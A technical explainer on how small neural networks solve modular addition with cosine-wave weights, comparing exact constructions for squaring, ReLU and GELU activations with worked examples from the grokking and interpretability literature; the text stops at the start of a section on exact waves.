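# How activation functions change exact solutions to modular addition

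## How can a network add numbers modulo p with waves?

Modular addition takes two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and returns the remainder after dividing a + b by p. The number p is called the modulus, and researchers usually choose a prime. If p = 7, then 5 + 4 = 2 mod 7, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. Sums wrap around the way hours do on a twelve-hour clock, where p = 12 and five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock.

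Researchers study how a small neural network adds numbers modulo p because the task is small enough to inspect completely. There are only p² possible questions (49 when p = 7, 12,769 when p = 113), so they can train a network on some of them, test it on the rest, and then look at every weight. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small arithmetic tables and found that some jumped from chance to perfect performance on unseen questions long after they had fitted the training questions. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking", and modular addition became its standard test case.

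Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analyzed one such network, a one-layer transformer they had trained on 30% of the pairs for p = 113. The network had turned each input number into sines and cosines at a handful of frequencies, and a sum of five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variance in its final scores. Deleting those five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while deleting the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly. In the same year, Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down wave-shaped weights by hand for a simpler network with no attention mechanism, the kind that much of the later theory concerns.

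### The network

The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries that are all 0 except for a single 1 marking which number it is. For p = 7, the number 5 becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Multiplying a row of weights by this vector picks out one weight, so each hidden neuron in effect holds two lookup tables, one with an entry for every possible a and one with an entry for every possible b. The encoding doesn't place 5 next to 6, or 6 next to 0, so any ordering or circular arrangement of the numbers has to come from the weights.

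Write uᵢ(a) and vᵢ(b) for the entries that neuron i looks up. The neuron adds them, which gives its pre-activation, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function. It then multiplies the result by an output weight wᵢ(c), one for each candidate answer c. Summing over all N neurons gives the score, or logit, of c:

logit(c) = Σᵢ wᵢ(c) · σ(uᵢ(a) + vᵢ(b))

The network predicts the c with the highest logit. Gromov uses this form, with separate tables for a and b, as do Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. Other researchers use the same table for both inputs in each neuron, so uᵢ = vᵢ and swapping a and b cannot change the output. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, use a shared-table network with 24 neurons and 3,216 weights for p = 67.

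The activation functions that matter most here differ mainly in how they behave near zero. Squaring, σ(x) = x², has a smooth graph that is flat at zero, and its second derivative is constant. The absolute value, |x|, has a V-shaped graph with a sharp corner at zero. ReLU, max(x, 0), also has a corner at zero because it equals x/2 + |x|/2, a straight line plus half the absolute value.

*Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced GELU, which is x times Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Far from zero, GELU is almost identical to ReLU. Near zero, it replaces ReLU's corner with a smooth curve that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. Its slope at zero is 1/2. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) gives its second derivative as φ(x)(2 −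 x²), where φ is the standard normal bell curve. The second derivative is about 0.8 at zero, so for small inputs GELU is roughly x/2 + 0.4x², a straight line plus a squared term. ReLU has no such approximation at zero because its corner is equally sharp at every scale.

### Numbers on a circle

Suppose a neuron's lookup table follows a cosine wave, so that its entry for the number j is cos(2πkj/p + φ). The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many full cycles the wave makes as j runs through the p inputs. The angle φ (not the bell curve above) is the phase, which sets where in the cycle the wave starts.

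A cosine is the horizontal position of a point moving round a circle, so a wave of frequency k places the numbers on a circle, where each step from j to j + 1 turns the point by the angle ω = 2πk/p. For p = 7 and k = 1, the seven numbers sit in order, a seventh of a turn apart. For k = 2, each step covers two sevenths of a turn, and the numbers go round twice before they return to the start. In both cases, adding numbers corresponds to adding angles. Seven steps always make a whole number of turns, so turning by 5 steps and then by 4 ends at the same point as turning by 2, which is 5 + 4 modulo 7.

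To read off the answer, the network can turn back by c steps for every candidate c and check how close it gets to the starting point. The cosine of the remaining angle measures this:

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at whole turns, so the score is 1 exactly when k(a + b − c) is a multiple of p. If p is prime and k is not a multiple of p, then p must divide a + b − c, and the only c between 0 and p − 1 that satisfies this is the correct answer. Morwani and colleagues state this identity as the basis of the method. The argument only requires that k and p share no factor greater than 1, which a prime p guarantees for every non-zero k. With p = 6 and k = 2, the candidates c and c + 3 land on the same point of the circle, so no readout at that frequency can distinguish them.

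For 5 + 4 mod 7 with k = 1, the scores are 1 for the correct answer, c = 2, about 0.62 for its neighbours 1 and 3, about −0.22 for 0 and 4, and about −0.90 for 5 and 6. The gap between the correct answer and the next-highest score shrinks as the modulus grows. At p = 113, it is only about 0.0015 with a single frequency.

Summing several frequencies widens the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong score, because the correct answer scores highest at every frequency while the closest wrong answers change from one frequency to the next. For p = 7 there are three distinct frequencies, since k and p − k give the same cosine. Summing all three gives the correct answer a score of 3 and every wrong answer a score of exactly −1/2. In general, summing all (p − 1)/2 frequencies gives the correct answer a score of (p − 1)/2 and every wrong answer −1/2. Nanda and colleagues' network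 uses five frequencies, so it falls between a single frequency and the full set. A wider gap also lets a network tolerate more error, because the correct answer still scores highest if every logit is off from its ideal value by less than half the gap.

### Why the activation has to multiply

The score formula contains a, b and c together inside one cosine, whereas the network has separate tables for each. Two textbook identities pull them apart:

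cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b)) cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b)) sin(ωc)

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb)

The output weights wᵢ(c) already multiply each neuron's output, so they can supply the wave in c. Multiplying a wave in a by a wave in b is harder, because the first layer only adds its two entries and the second layer only takes weighted sums of neurons. The activation function therefore has to create any product of a function of a and a function of b.

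Without such a product, the task is impossible with any weights. If σ(x) = x, the logit for c has the form F_c(a) + G_c(b). Summed over all p² questions, the logits of the correct answers then equal the logits of the answers that are one too high. For a fixed a, as b runs through its values, the correct answer takes each value c once, and so does the answer that is one too high. Both totals therefore contain each F_c(a) exactly once and, by the same reasoning, each G_c(b) exactly once. But a network that always ranked the correct answer first would have a larger total for the correct answers, so no linear network can solve the task.

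Pearce and colleagues show how close a linear network comes to adding modulo p. If a and b are points on the circle, adding them as arrows gives an arrow along the line that halves the angle between them, so its direction encodes (a + b)/2 instead of a + b. With p = 7 and k = 1, the arrow for 5 and 4 points 4.5 sevenths of the way round, and the arrow for 1 and 1 points one seventh of the way round. Both pairs add to 2 modulo 7, but their arrows point in opposite directions, so a linear readout that gives 2 a high score for one must give it a low score for the other. An even activation function, meaning one with the same output for x and −x, such as x² or |x|, fixes this.

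For squaring, the algebra shows the product directly. If a neuron's two entries are cos A and cos B, then

(cos A + cos B)² = cos²A + cos²B + 2 cos A cos B

and 2 cos A cos B equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). The wave in a + b is there, along with leftovers that the other neurons have to cancel. ReLU's case is less direct. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, split it into x/2 and |x|/2 and point out that the x/2 half can only add a term in a to a term in b, exactly like the linear network above. The useful work falls to |x|/2, which does produce a wave in a + b, but with further waves at higher frequencies that squaring never creates.

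Experiments agree with the algebra. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a ReLU network on all pairs for p = 23 and then swapped its activation without retraining. With x² or |x|, it still got every sum right. With plain x, its accuracy fell to 4.1%, about chance for 23 possible answers. This test doesn't show whether a network trained with a linear activation from the start could find some other partial solution, but *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) reports that such a network can hardly fit even its training set, while x² and ReLU both generalise well with a suitable penalty on large weights.

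### What "exact" can mean

Squaring and ReLU can both support a wave solution, but they differ in how good that solution is. The literature on this difference is hard to interpret because researchers use "exact" and "solution" for at least three different claims.

The most demanding is exact logits: the network's scores equal the intended formula, with no error, for every a, b and c. One has to ask which formula. Pearce and colleagues call their squaring network "provably exact", and its logits do follow a formula without error, but that formula is cos²(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(ω(a + b − c)), up to a constant scale, and not the bare cosine. The extra factor makes the scores smaller for some pairs than for others. It does not depend on c, and for odd p it is never zero, so it leaves the ranking alone. (Researchers speak of "clock" logits when there is no such factor, and of "pizza" logits when the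 factor is |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|.)

Exact answers are a weaker requirement. The correct c must have the highest logit for every input pair, but the logits can otherwise take any values. Pearce and colleagues' proof aims to establish exactness in this sense. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) calls it "exact realization" and counts a tie for first place as a mistake. The paper proves that two hidden neurons are enough if the activation is a sine.

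A network with exact logits always answers correctly if the formula peaks at the correct answer, but a network can also answer correctly every time without exact logits. He and colleagues work out the logits of an idealised squaring network that uses all frequencies equally. For 5 + 4 mod 7, their formula gives a score of 2.5 (again up to scale) to the correct answer, 2, a score of 0.75 to 3 and 1, which are 5 + 5 and 4 + 4 mod 7, and −1 to everything else. They call this a "flawed indicator", but the sum is still right because the correct answer has the highest score.

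The weakest claim is that the network becomes correct as its width N grows without limit. Gromov's hand-written weights have random phases, so the leftover waves from different neurons cancel only on average. He says that the solution is approximate and that adding neurons can bring the error as close to zero as desired, but elsewhere in the same paper he calls it "the exact solution". *Feature emergence via margin maximization* describes its own construction, which has 4(p − 1) neurons and phases that are chosen rather than random, as a special case of Gromov's scheme.

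When the phases are chosen this carefully, the leftover terms cancel completely at a finite width. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes cosine weights as exact for quadratic activations in this sense, crediting Pearce and colleagues and Morwani and colleagues. Cosine weights with random phases are not exact in the same way.

A network whose logits become correct only in the limit of infinite width can still give exact answers at a finite width, once its errors are less than half the gap between the highest logit and the next. Gromov saw this when he used his weights for the squaring activation in networks with other activations. ReLU also reached 100% accuracy but needed more neurons than squaring did, and GELU reached it only at very large width. He measured these accuracies but did not prove that the weights should work for either activation.

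## Why does squaring give an exact solution?

A squaring neuron produces the wave in a + b that the task needs, along with several leftover waves. The neurons' phases determine whether these leftover waves cancel completely across neurons.

### Gromov's weights

Every neuron in Gromov's network has one frequency k, which all three of its tables share, and three phases. With ω = 2πk/p as before, the tables are:

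u(a) = cos(ωa + φ₁)

v(b) = cos(ωb + φ₂)

w(c) = cos(ωc + φ₃)

The first neuron has frequency 1, the next has frequency 2, and so on. After p neurons the frequencies repeat with new random phases, so widening the network further only adds copies of the same frequencies.

Call the three angles A, B and C. Squaring the pre-activation gives

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

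The output weight then multiplies everything by cos C. Since cos X cos Y = ½cos(X + Y) + ½cos(X − Y), each of the four cosines splits into two waves and the constant becomes cos C, which makes nine waves in all. The useful one is ½cos(A + B − C), or written out:

½cos(ω(a + b − c) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃)

If the phases are arbitrary, they shift this wave's peak away from the correct answer by a different amount in each neuron. Gromov's condition removes the shift:

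φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) wrote out the expansion under this condition in *To Grok or Not to Grok*. The useful wave is the only one of the nine whose phase cancels.

| Angle of the wave | Size | Phase that remains |
|---|---|---|
| ω(a + b − c) | ½ | none |
| ω(a + b + c) | ½ | 2φ₁ + 2φ₂ |
| ω(a − b − c) | ½ | −2φ₂ |
| ω(a − b + c) | ½ | 2φ₁ |
| ω(2a − c) | ¼ | φ₁ − φ₂ |
| ω(2a + c) | ¼ | 3φ₁ + φ₂ |
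| ω(2b − c) | ¼ | φ₂ − φ₁ |
| ω(2b + c) | ¼ | φ₁ + 3φ₂ |
| ωc | 1 | φ₁ + φ₂ |

For the correct c, the useful wave equals ½ at every frequency, so N neurons together contribute N/2. For a wrong c, the angles over one full run of p frequencies spread evenly round the circle, so their cosines add up to zero. The useful waves therefore add up to a spike at the correct answer, and their sum is exactly zero everywhere else when N is a multiple of p.

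The other eight waves have phases that vary at random from neuron to neuron, so they cancel only partly. Their combined variance is about 1 per neuron, so their sum over N independent neurons is typically about √N in size. With 100 neurons that is about 10, compared with a spike of 50, and with 10,000 neurons it is about 100, compared with a spike of 5,000. Quadrupling the width halves the relative error, but no finite width brings it to zero.

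Doshi and colleagues therefore claim 100% accuracy for these weights only when the network is wide enough. They also note that the leftover terms affect the network's loss much more than its accuracy, because their loss function penalises any deviation from the target scores. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves a similar result for ReLU, in which wave weights with random phases give the right answer with a probability that tends to 1 as width grows.

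Training finds better phases than random ones. In Gromov's trained networks, φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clusters around zero, as the condition requires, but the phases of different neurons are not independent. These networks reach perfect accuracy at a smaller width than the formula does. Gromov attributes this to the optimiser tuning individual phases so that the leftover terms cancel better.

A variant in his appendix suggests how to cancel them completely. If the tables contain complex exponentials such as exp(iA) instead of cosines, the square has only three terms:

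(exp(iA) + exp(iB))² = exp(2iA) + exp(2iB) + 2exp(i(A + B))

After multiplication by the output weight, the two unwanted terms have phases φ₁ − φ₂ and φ₂ − φ₁. A second neuron with the same φ₁ but with φ₂ shifted by half a turn produces these terms with opposite signs, so they cancel when the two neurons' outputs are added. This shift changes v to −v, and the phase condition then changes w to −w. The same pairing works for real tables.

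### Two neurons for each product

For any two numbers u and v,

(u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv

Two squaring neurons can compute the product u(a)v(b)w(c), up to a factor of 4. One has the tables u and v and the output weights w, and the other has u, −v and −w. The terms u(a)² and v(b)² appear in both squares, and the opposite output weights cancel them, so the two outputs add up to 4u(a)v(b)w(c).

Squaring allows an exact solution at finite width because the task needs products of a function of a and a function of b, and this identity writes each product as a difference of two squares. The identity works for any functions, not only waves. Morwani and colleagues describe a network without waves that gives each of the p² questions its own pair of neurons. For each pair, u is 1 at its question's value of a and 0 elsewhere, v is 1 at its question's value of b and 0 elsewhere, and w has weight only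 on the right answer. The product is zero for every other question, so the logits are exactly 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest. The same design could store any table of answers, including a random one, but it needs 2p² neurons, or 25,538 for p = 113.

Waves bring the number down because a few products serve all questions at once. The two identities from the previous section expand the score into four products:

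cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos ωa cos ωb cos ωc − sin ωa sin ωb cos ωc + sin ωa cos ωb sin ωc + cos ωa sin ωb sin ωc

Each product takes two neurons, which makes eight per frequency. There are (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies, so the whole network has 4(p − 1) neurons. That is 24 for p = 7 and 448 for p = 113.

A sine is a cosine shifted by a quarter turn, so all eight neurons have the form of Gromov's weights. For the first product, the phases (φ₁, φ₂, φ₃) are (0, 0, 0) and (0, π, π). For the second, they are (π/2, −π/2, 0) and (π/2, π/2, π). In every case φ₁ + φ₂ equals φ₃, up to whole turns. Entering all eight pairs (φ₁, φ₂) in any row of the table except the first gives phases whose directions cancel exactly, which random phases do only in the limit.

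### The sum over all frequencies

The eight neurons for one frequency give 4cos(ω(a + b − c)). To add up the frequencies, write s = a + b − c and start from the sum of cos(2πks/p) over k = 0, 1, ..., p − 1. It equals p if s is a multiple of p, and 0 otherwise. The term for k = 0 is always 1, so removing it leaves p − 1 or −1. The remaining frequencies come in pairs, k and p − k, with equal cosines, and keeping one from each pair halves the total. This gives the totals stated earlier, (p − 1)/2 for the correct answer and −½ for every wrong one:

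Σ cos(2πks/p) = (p/2) · [c = a + b] − ½

where the bracket is 1 if c is the correct answer modulo p and 0 if it isn't. This is an exact spike plus a constant. Morwani and colleagues print 0 for the wrong answers instead of −½. The slip is harmless, because a constant added to every logit changes neither the ranking nor the gaps. With the factor 4 included, waves of height 1 give 2(p − 1) for the correct answer and −2 for each of the others.

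Morwani and colleagues needed this network for a proof about which solutions training tends to find. The proof concerns the margin, which is the smallest gap, over all questions, between the correct logit and the highest wrong one. They ask how large the margin can be for weights of a given total size, measured as the sum of the cubes of the neurons' lengths. A neuron's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For squaring networks with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, they prove that every network with the largest possible margin has one frequency per neuron, satisfies the phase condition, and uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. The phase condition follows because a wave neuron's average contribution to the gap is proportional to cos(φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃), which is largest when φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃ (mod 2π). They also trained a squaring network with 500 neurons for p = 71, using a penalty based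 on the same measure of size. Its margin approached the theoretical maximum, and almost all the power in each neuron's input table ended up at a single frequency.

Other exact constructions have similar widths. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) uses 8p neurons, or 4p when p is odd, since the upper half of the frequencies then repeats the lower half. To fill a wider network, it copies the neurons and divides their weights by the cube root of the number of copies. This leaves the logits unchanged because each is a sum of products of three weights, two from the input tables and one from the output. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) covers sums of m numbers and gives a sufficient width of 2^(2m−1) · (p − 1)/2. This equals 4(p − 1) for two numbers and 2,944 for four numbers with p = 47. The paper notes that a smaller width may be enough.

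Six neurons per frequency are enough to add two numbers if their phases are φ₁ = πj/3, φ₂ = 4πj/3 and φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, where j runs from 0 to 5. Each leftover phase in the table is then πj/3 times a whole number not divisible by 6, so the six terms with that phase cancel. The six neurons add up to exactly 3cos(ω(a + b − c)), and the full network has 3(p − 1) neurons instead of 4(p − 1).

### One table for both inputs

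The product identity needs a partner neuron that reverses the sign of b's table but not a's. A neuron that uses the same table for a and b cannot do this, so Pearce and colleagues instead cancel the unwanted waves by spacing the phases of n neurons evenly round the circle. They first present this arrangement with ReLU, which does not make it exact, and then prove that squaring does.

With a shared table, φ₁ and φ₂ are the same phase φ, and the phase condition becomes φ₃ = 2φ. The output wave's phase turns twice as fast as the input wave's from one neuron to the next. Numbering the neurons j = 0, 1, ..., n − 1 and writing θ = 2π/n for the spacing, the tables of neuron j are

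u(a) = cos(ωa − jθ), with the same table for b

w(c) = cos(ωc − 2jθ)

The proof starts by writing the sum of two cosines as a product:

cos(ωa − jθ) + cos(ωb − jθ) = 2cos(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(ω(a + b)/2 − jθ)

The first cosine on the right is the same in every neuron, because the phases cancel in the difference between a and b. Squaring gives 4D · cos²(ω(a + b)/2 − jθ), where

D = cos²(ω(a − b)/2) = cos²(πk(a − b)/p)

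Next, multiply by the output weight, using the identity

cos²X cos Y = ¼[2cos Y + cos(2X − Y) + cos(2X + Y)]

with X = ω(a + b)/2 − jθ and Y = ωc − 2jθ. The phases cancel in 2X − Y but not in the other two terms, so neuron j contributes

D · [cos(ω(a + b − c)) + 2cos(ωc − 2jθ) + cos(ω(a + b + c) − 4jθ)]

The first term does not depend on j, so its sum over n neurons is nD · cos(ω(a + b − c)). The other two terms have to vanish when summed over j. The angle of the middle term changes by 2θ = 4π/n from one neuron to the next, and the angle of the last term changes by 4θ = 8π/n. A sum of n cosines whose angles step by 2πm/n is zero unless n divides m. So the middle term, with m = 2, vanishes for every n except 1 and 2, and the last term, with m = 4, vanishes for every n except 1, 2 and 4.

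Pearce and colleagues require more than two neurons for the middle term and more than four for the last. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, since n = 3 also works. With three neurons, the angle in the last term increases by 8π/3 from one neuron to the next. That is one full turn plus a third of a turn, so the three angles are evenly spaced and their contributions cancel.

Four neurons fail. The last term then steps by a full turn, so it has the same value in every neuron, and the logits become

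4D · [cos(ω(a + b − c)) + cos(ω(a + b + c))] = 8D · cos(ω(a + b)) · cos(ωc)

Since cos(ωc) is the same for c and p − c, every answer except 0 ties with another. Whenever cos(ω(a + b)) is positive, c = 0 has the highest logit, whatever the correct answer is. Four evenly spaced neurons fail this way because squaring gives x and −x the same output. Neurons on opposite sides of the circle have opposite pre-activations, and doubling their phases gives them identical output weights, so they are duplicates. The four neurons are therefore equivalent to two distinct ones, while six are equivalent to three and compute twice the output of the three-neuron network.

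### What the factor D does

With n = 3 or n ≥ 5, the logits at one frequency are exactly

n · cos²(πk(a − b)/p) · cos(ω(a + b − c))

The squared cosine is the extra factor mentioned earlier, which changes the height of the wave but not the ranking of the answers. It equals 1 when a = b. For odd p and a frequency that shares no factor with p, it is smallest when k(a − b) is as close as possible to half a turn, where it equals sin²(π/(2p)). That is about 0.05 for p = 7 and 0.0002 for p = 113. (For even p and odd k it reaches zero when a and b are p/2 apart, and then every answer ties.)

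Three squaring neurons therefore add correctly modulo 113 if the arithmetic is exact. With waves of height 1, the largest logit is 3, but on the worst questions the correct answer's logit exceeds those of its neighbours by less than a millionth. A slight error in the weights could then give a wrong answer the largest logit.

Using more frequencies helps because D is small for different questions at different frequencies. For 1 + 4 mod 7, D is 0.05 at k = 1, 0.81 at k = 2 and 0.39 at k = 3. Over all (p − 1)/2 frequencies, the values of D add up to (p − 2)/4 for every pair with a ≠ b, so the correct answer gets the same score on every such question. With three neurons per frequency and p = 113, the network has 168 neurons, and the correct answer leads by about 42, compared with less than a millionth with one frequency.

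### Extra peaks at 2a and 2b

Although the full set of frequencies removes the weak spots, the sum of these logits is not a clean spike. Since cos²(x/2) = ½ + ½cos x, the logits at one frequency, divided by n, are

½cos(ω(a + b − c)) + ¼cos(ω(2a − c)) + ¼cos(ω(2b − c))

Each of these waves becomes a spike when summed over all frequencies. The first gives a spike at c = a + b, and the others give spikes at c = 2a and c = 2b, all modulo p. He and colleagues derive the total, which for waves of height 1 is

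logit(c) = (n/2) · {(p/2)[c = a + b] + (p/4)[c = 2a] + (p/4)[c = 2b] − 1}

The extra peaks are half as high as the correct one, measured from the common floor. If a and b differ and p is odd, the three peaks fall on three different answers, and the correct one is np/8 higher than the other two. If a = b, all three fall on the correct answer and add up to a peak twice the usual height.

Their result requires the same number of neurons at each frequency, equal weight scales, and phases that make the waves with phase 2φ sum to zero within each frequency, and the waves with phase 4φ do the same. Pearce and colleagues' proof uses the same two cancellations, so three evenly spaced neurons per frequency are enough, though even spacing isn't required.

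The earlier table shows that the extra peaks come from the waves in 2a − c and 2b − c, which have phases φ₁ − φ₂ and φ₂ − φ₁. When a and b have different tables, these phases can vary from neuron to neuron, so the waves can cancel. When a and b share a table, both phases are zero in every neuron, so the two waves add up just as the useful wave does. Each has size ¼ and the useful wave has size ½, so the extra peaks are half as high. No choice of φ can remove them as long as each shared table is a single cosine and the output phase is 2φ.

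The sum 5 + 4 mod 7 shows the arithmetic. Start with one frequency, k = 1, and three neurons. Their pre-activations are about −1.123, −0.658 and 1.782, and squaring turns these into 1.262, 0.433 and 3.175. For the correct answer, c = 2, the output weights are −0.223, −0.733 and 0.956. The logit is therefore

1.262 × (−0.223) + 0.433 × (−0.733) + 3.175 × 0.956 ≈ 2.44

The formula gives the same value, since 3cos²(π/7) ≈ 2.44. Repeating the calculation for every c gives the first row below. The second row adds three neurons for each of the other two frequencies, and the last row uses separate tables and the product identity. All the waves have height 1.

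| Network | c = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 neurons, shared tables, k = 1 | −0.54 | 1.52 | 2.44 | 1.52 | −0.54 | −2.19 | −2.19 |
| 9 neurons, shared tables, all frequencies | −1.5 | 1.125 | 3.75 | 1.125 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 24 neurons, separate tables, all frequencies | −2 | −2 | 12 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

In the nine-neuron network, the extra peaks at 3 and 1 rise 2.625 above the floor of −1.5, while the peak at the correct answer rises 5.25 above it. All three networks follow their formulas exactly and give the correct answer, but only the 24-neuron network, which has no extra peaks, has logits that form a spike plus a constant.

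The extra peaks matter little once the weights are large. Networks usually turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. With softmax, the nine-neuron network gives the correct answer a probability of about 86%. Doubling every weight multiplies the logits by eight, because each logit is a sum of products of three weights. The combined probability of the wrong answers then falls below two in a billion. He and colleagues prove that, in general, the probability of the correct answer approaches 1 as the weights grow.

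They also measured how the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, changes when the network departs from these conditions. With p = 23, 128 neurons and a fixed weight scale, the loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all eleven. With all eleven frequencies but phases from only a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, which is higher than the loss of about 3.14 from giving all 23 answers equal probability.

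## What changes when ReLU replaces squaring?

Pearce and colleagues say their evenly spaced construction has "a few wrinkles" when ReLU replaces squaring. They do not say how large the wrinkles are, but a direct calculation gives their size, starting from the waves that add up to the ReLU of a cosine.

### The waves in a clipped cosine

When a cosine passes through ReLU, the positive half of each cycle stays as it is and the negative half becomes zero. The result still repeats once per cycle, so it is a sum of harmonics, which are waves whose frequencies are whole multiples of the original one. This sum is called a Fourier series, and for ReLU it is

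ReLU(cos t) = 1/π + ½cos t + (2/π) · [cos 2t/3 − cos 4t/15 + cos 6t/35 − cos 8t/63 + ...]

The general term in the bracket is (−1)^(m+1) cos(2mt)/(4m² − 1). Squaring gives cos²t = ½ + ½cos 2t, which has only a constant and the second harmonic. ReLU also produces a constant and the second harmonic, but it adds the original wave, ½cos t, and every higher even harmonic. Since ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, the original wave comes from x/2 and the even harmonics come from |x|/2. Relative to the second harmonic, even harmonic h has size 3/(h² − 1), so the fourth is 20% as large, the sixth 8.6% and the eighth 4.8%. The harmonics shrink this slowly because ReLU's graph has a corner.

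The second harmonic is the one the task needs. In the shared-table network with n neurons, neuron j has the pre-activation

2cos(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(t − jθ), where t = ω(a + b)/2 and θ = 2π/n

The angle t is half the angle of the sum, so the second harmonic, which doubles t, gives the angle of the sum. All the neurons share the factor in front. If it is positive, ReLU passes it through. If it is negative, it flips the sign of the cosine, which is the same as moving t by half a turn and leaves every even harmonic unchanged. Each logit therefore carries the factor |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|, whereas squaring gives the square of that cosine. Apart from the wrinkles, these are "pizza" logits.

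### Which harmonics survive the sum

The output weight of neuron j is cos(ωc − 2jθ). Multiplying harmonic h by it gives two waves:

½cos(ht − ωc − (h − 2)jθ) + ½cos(ht + ωc − (h + 2)jθ)

When we sum over n evenly spaced neurons, the left-hand wave vanishes unless n divides h − 2, and the right-hand wave unless n divides h + 2. For h = 2, the left-hand wave always remains, and it is the desired wave in a + b − c.

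With five neurons, the even harmonics that get through are the 2nd, 8th, 12th, 18th, 22nd and so on. The 8th is 3/63 (4.8%) of the wanted term and the 12th is 3/143 (2.1%). All the later ones are below 1%. The logits are

logit(c) = (10/3π) · |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · [cos(2t − ωc) − (3/63)cos(8t + ωc) − (3/143)cos(12t − ωc) + ...]

The original wave, h = 1, disappears for every n except 1 and 3. He and colleagues make the same point about wide trained networks: when the phases are symmetric, the linear half of ReLU cancels and |x|/2 determines the output. Three neurons are enough for squaring but not for ReLU, because the linear half does not cancel in the sum and leaves a wave about 2.4 times the size of the wanted one.

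For odd n, the nearest surviving harmonics are 2n − 2 and 2n + 2, with sizes close to 3/(4n²). Tripling the width keeps it odd and cuts these sizes to about a ninth. Even n does worse, because the nearest survivors are n − 2 and n + 2, with sizes close to 3/n². Opposite neurons, which are duplicates under squaring, combine under ReLU through ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, so an even number of ReLU neurons is equivalent to half as many absolute-value neurons. Ten neurons have the same survivors as five, and their logits are exactly twice as large. Six neurons are worse than five, because the fourth harmonic survives at 20%.

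### Why the answers can still be right

For any one question, a and b are fixed, and every surviving term is a wave in c with the same frequency. These waves add up to a single wave of that frequency. The logits therefore still follow a perfect cosine in c, but its height is slightly wrong and its peak is slightly to one side of the correct answer.

The peak's height doesn't affect how the candidates rank. They sit 2π/p apart on the circle, so the correct one ranks first as long as the peak is off by less than half that distance, π/p.

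With five neurons the displacement has a simple formula. Let t′ be the angle from t to the nearest multiple of a tenth of a turn, so that t′ lies between −18° and 18°. Measured from the corresponding point on the output circle, the peak should be at 2t′. It is actually at the angle Ψ for which

tan Ψ = √5 · tan t′

The two agree when t′ is 0 or ±18°, and in between they differ by at most 0.0265 radians (about 1.5°). The height of the wave varies between 94% and 111% of its intended value.

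At p = 67, half the distance between candidates is 0.0469 radians, so five neurons get every sum right. Pearce and colleagues found this by fixing the input numbers on a circle and training the remaining 20 weights of a five-neuron ReLU network. The trained network had perfect accuracy, and its neurons were spaced almost evenly around the circle. Five neurons still suffice at p = 113, where half the distance is 0.0278 radians, but at the next prime, 127, it shrinks to 0.0247 and about a quarter of the sums are wrong.

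| Neurons | Nearest surviving harmonics | Size relative to the wanted wave | Largest error in the peak's angle (radians) | Every answer right for all odd p up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8th and 12th | 4.8% and 2.1% | 0.0265 | 117 |
| 6 | 4th and 8th | 20% and 4.8% | 0.154 | 19 |
| 7 | 12th and 16th | 2.1% and 1.2% | 0.0092 | 341 |
| 8 | 6th and 10th | 8.6% and 3.0% | 0.055 | 55 |
| 10 | 8th and 12th | 4.8% and 2.1% | 0.0265 | 117 |

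The angle error falls faster than the harmonics do, roughly as 3/n³ for odd n. The two nearest surviving harmonics shift the peak in opposite directions, and their sizes get closer as n grows, so most of the shift cancels. This is why going from five neurons to seven nearly triples the largest safe modulus.

At p = 113, though, the correct answer scores only about a millionth higher than its neighbour on the worst inputs, a margin similar to that of the three squaring neurons in the previous section. A trained network can widen this margin by using several frequencies. The 24-neuron ReLU network that Pearce and colleagues trained for p = 67 used four (4, 5, 7 and 26).

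For 5 + 4 mod 7 with k = 1, the five pre-activations are about −1.123, −1.687, 0.081, 1.737 and 0.993. ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero. For the correct answer, c = 2, the logit is

0.081 × (−0.996) + 1.737 × 0.858 + 0.993 × (−0.393) ≈ 1.02

Without the extra harmonics, it would be 0.956. The neighbouring answers 3 and 1, which tie under squaring, score 0.648 and 0.625 with ReLU. The peak is shifted towards 3 by 0.014 radians, but the shift would have to reach 0.449 radians before 3 scored highest.

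### Waves that are exact after all

A finite sum of clipped cosines has corners as t varies, while the target wave is smooth, so no finite number of these neurons can match it at every angle. But the inputs are whole numbers, so the match only needs to hold when t is a multiple of π/p.

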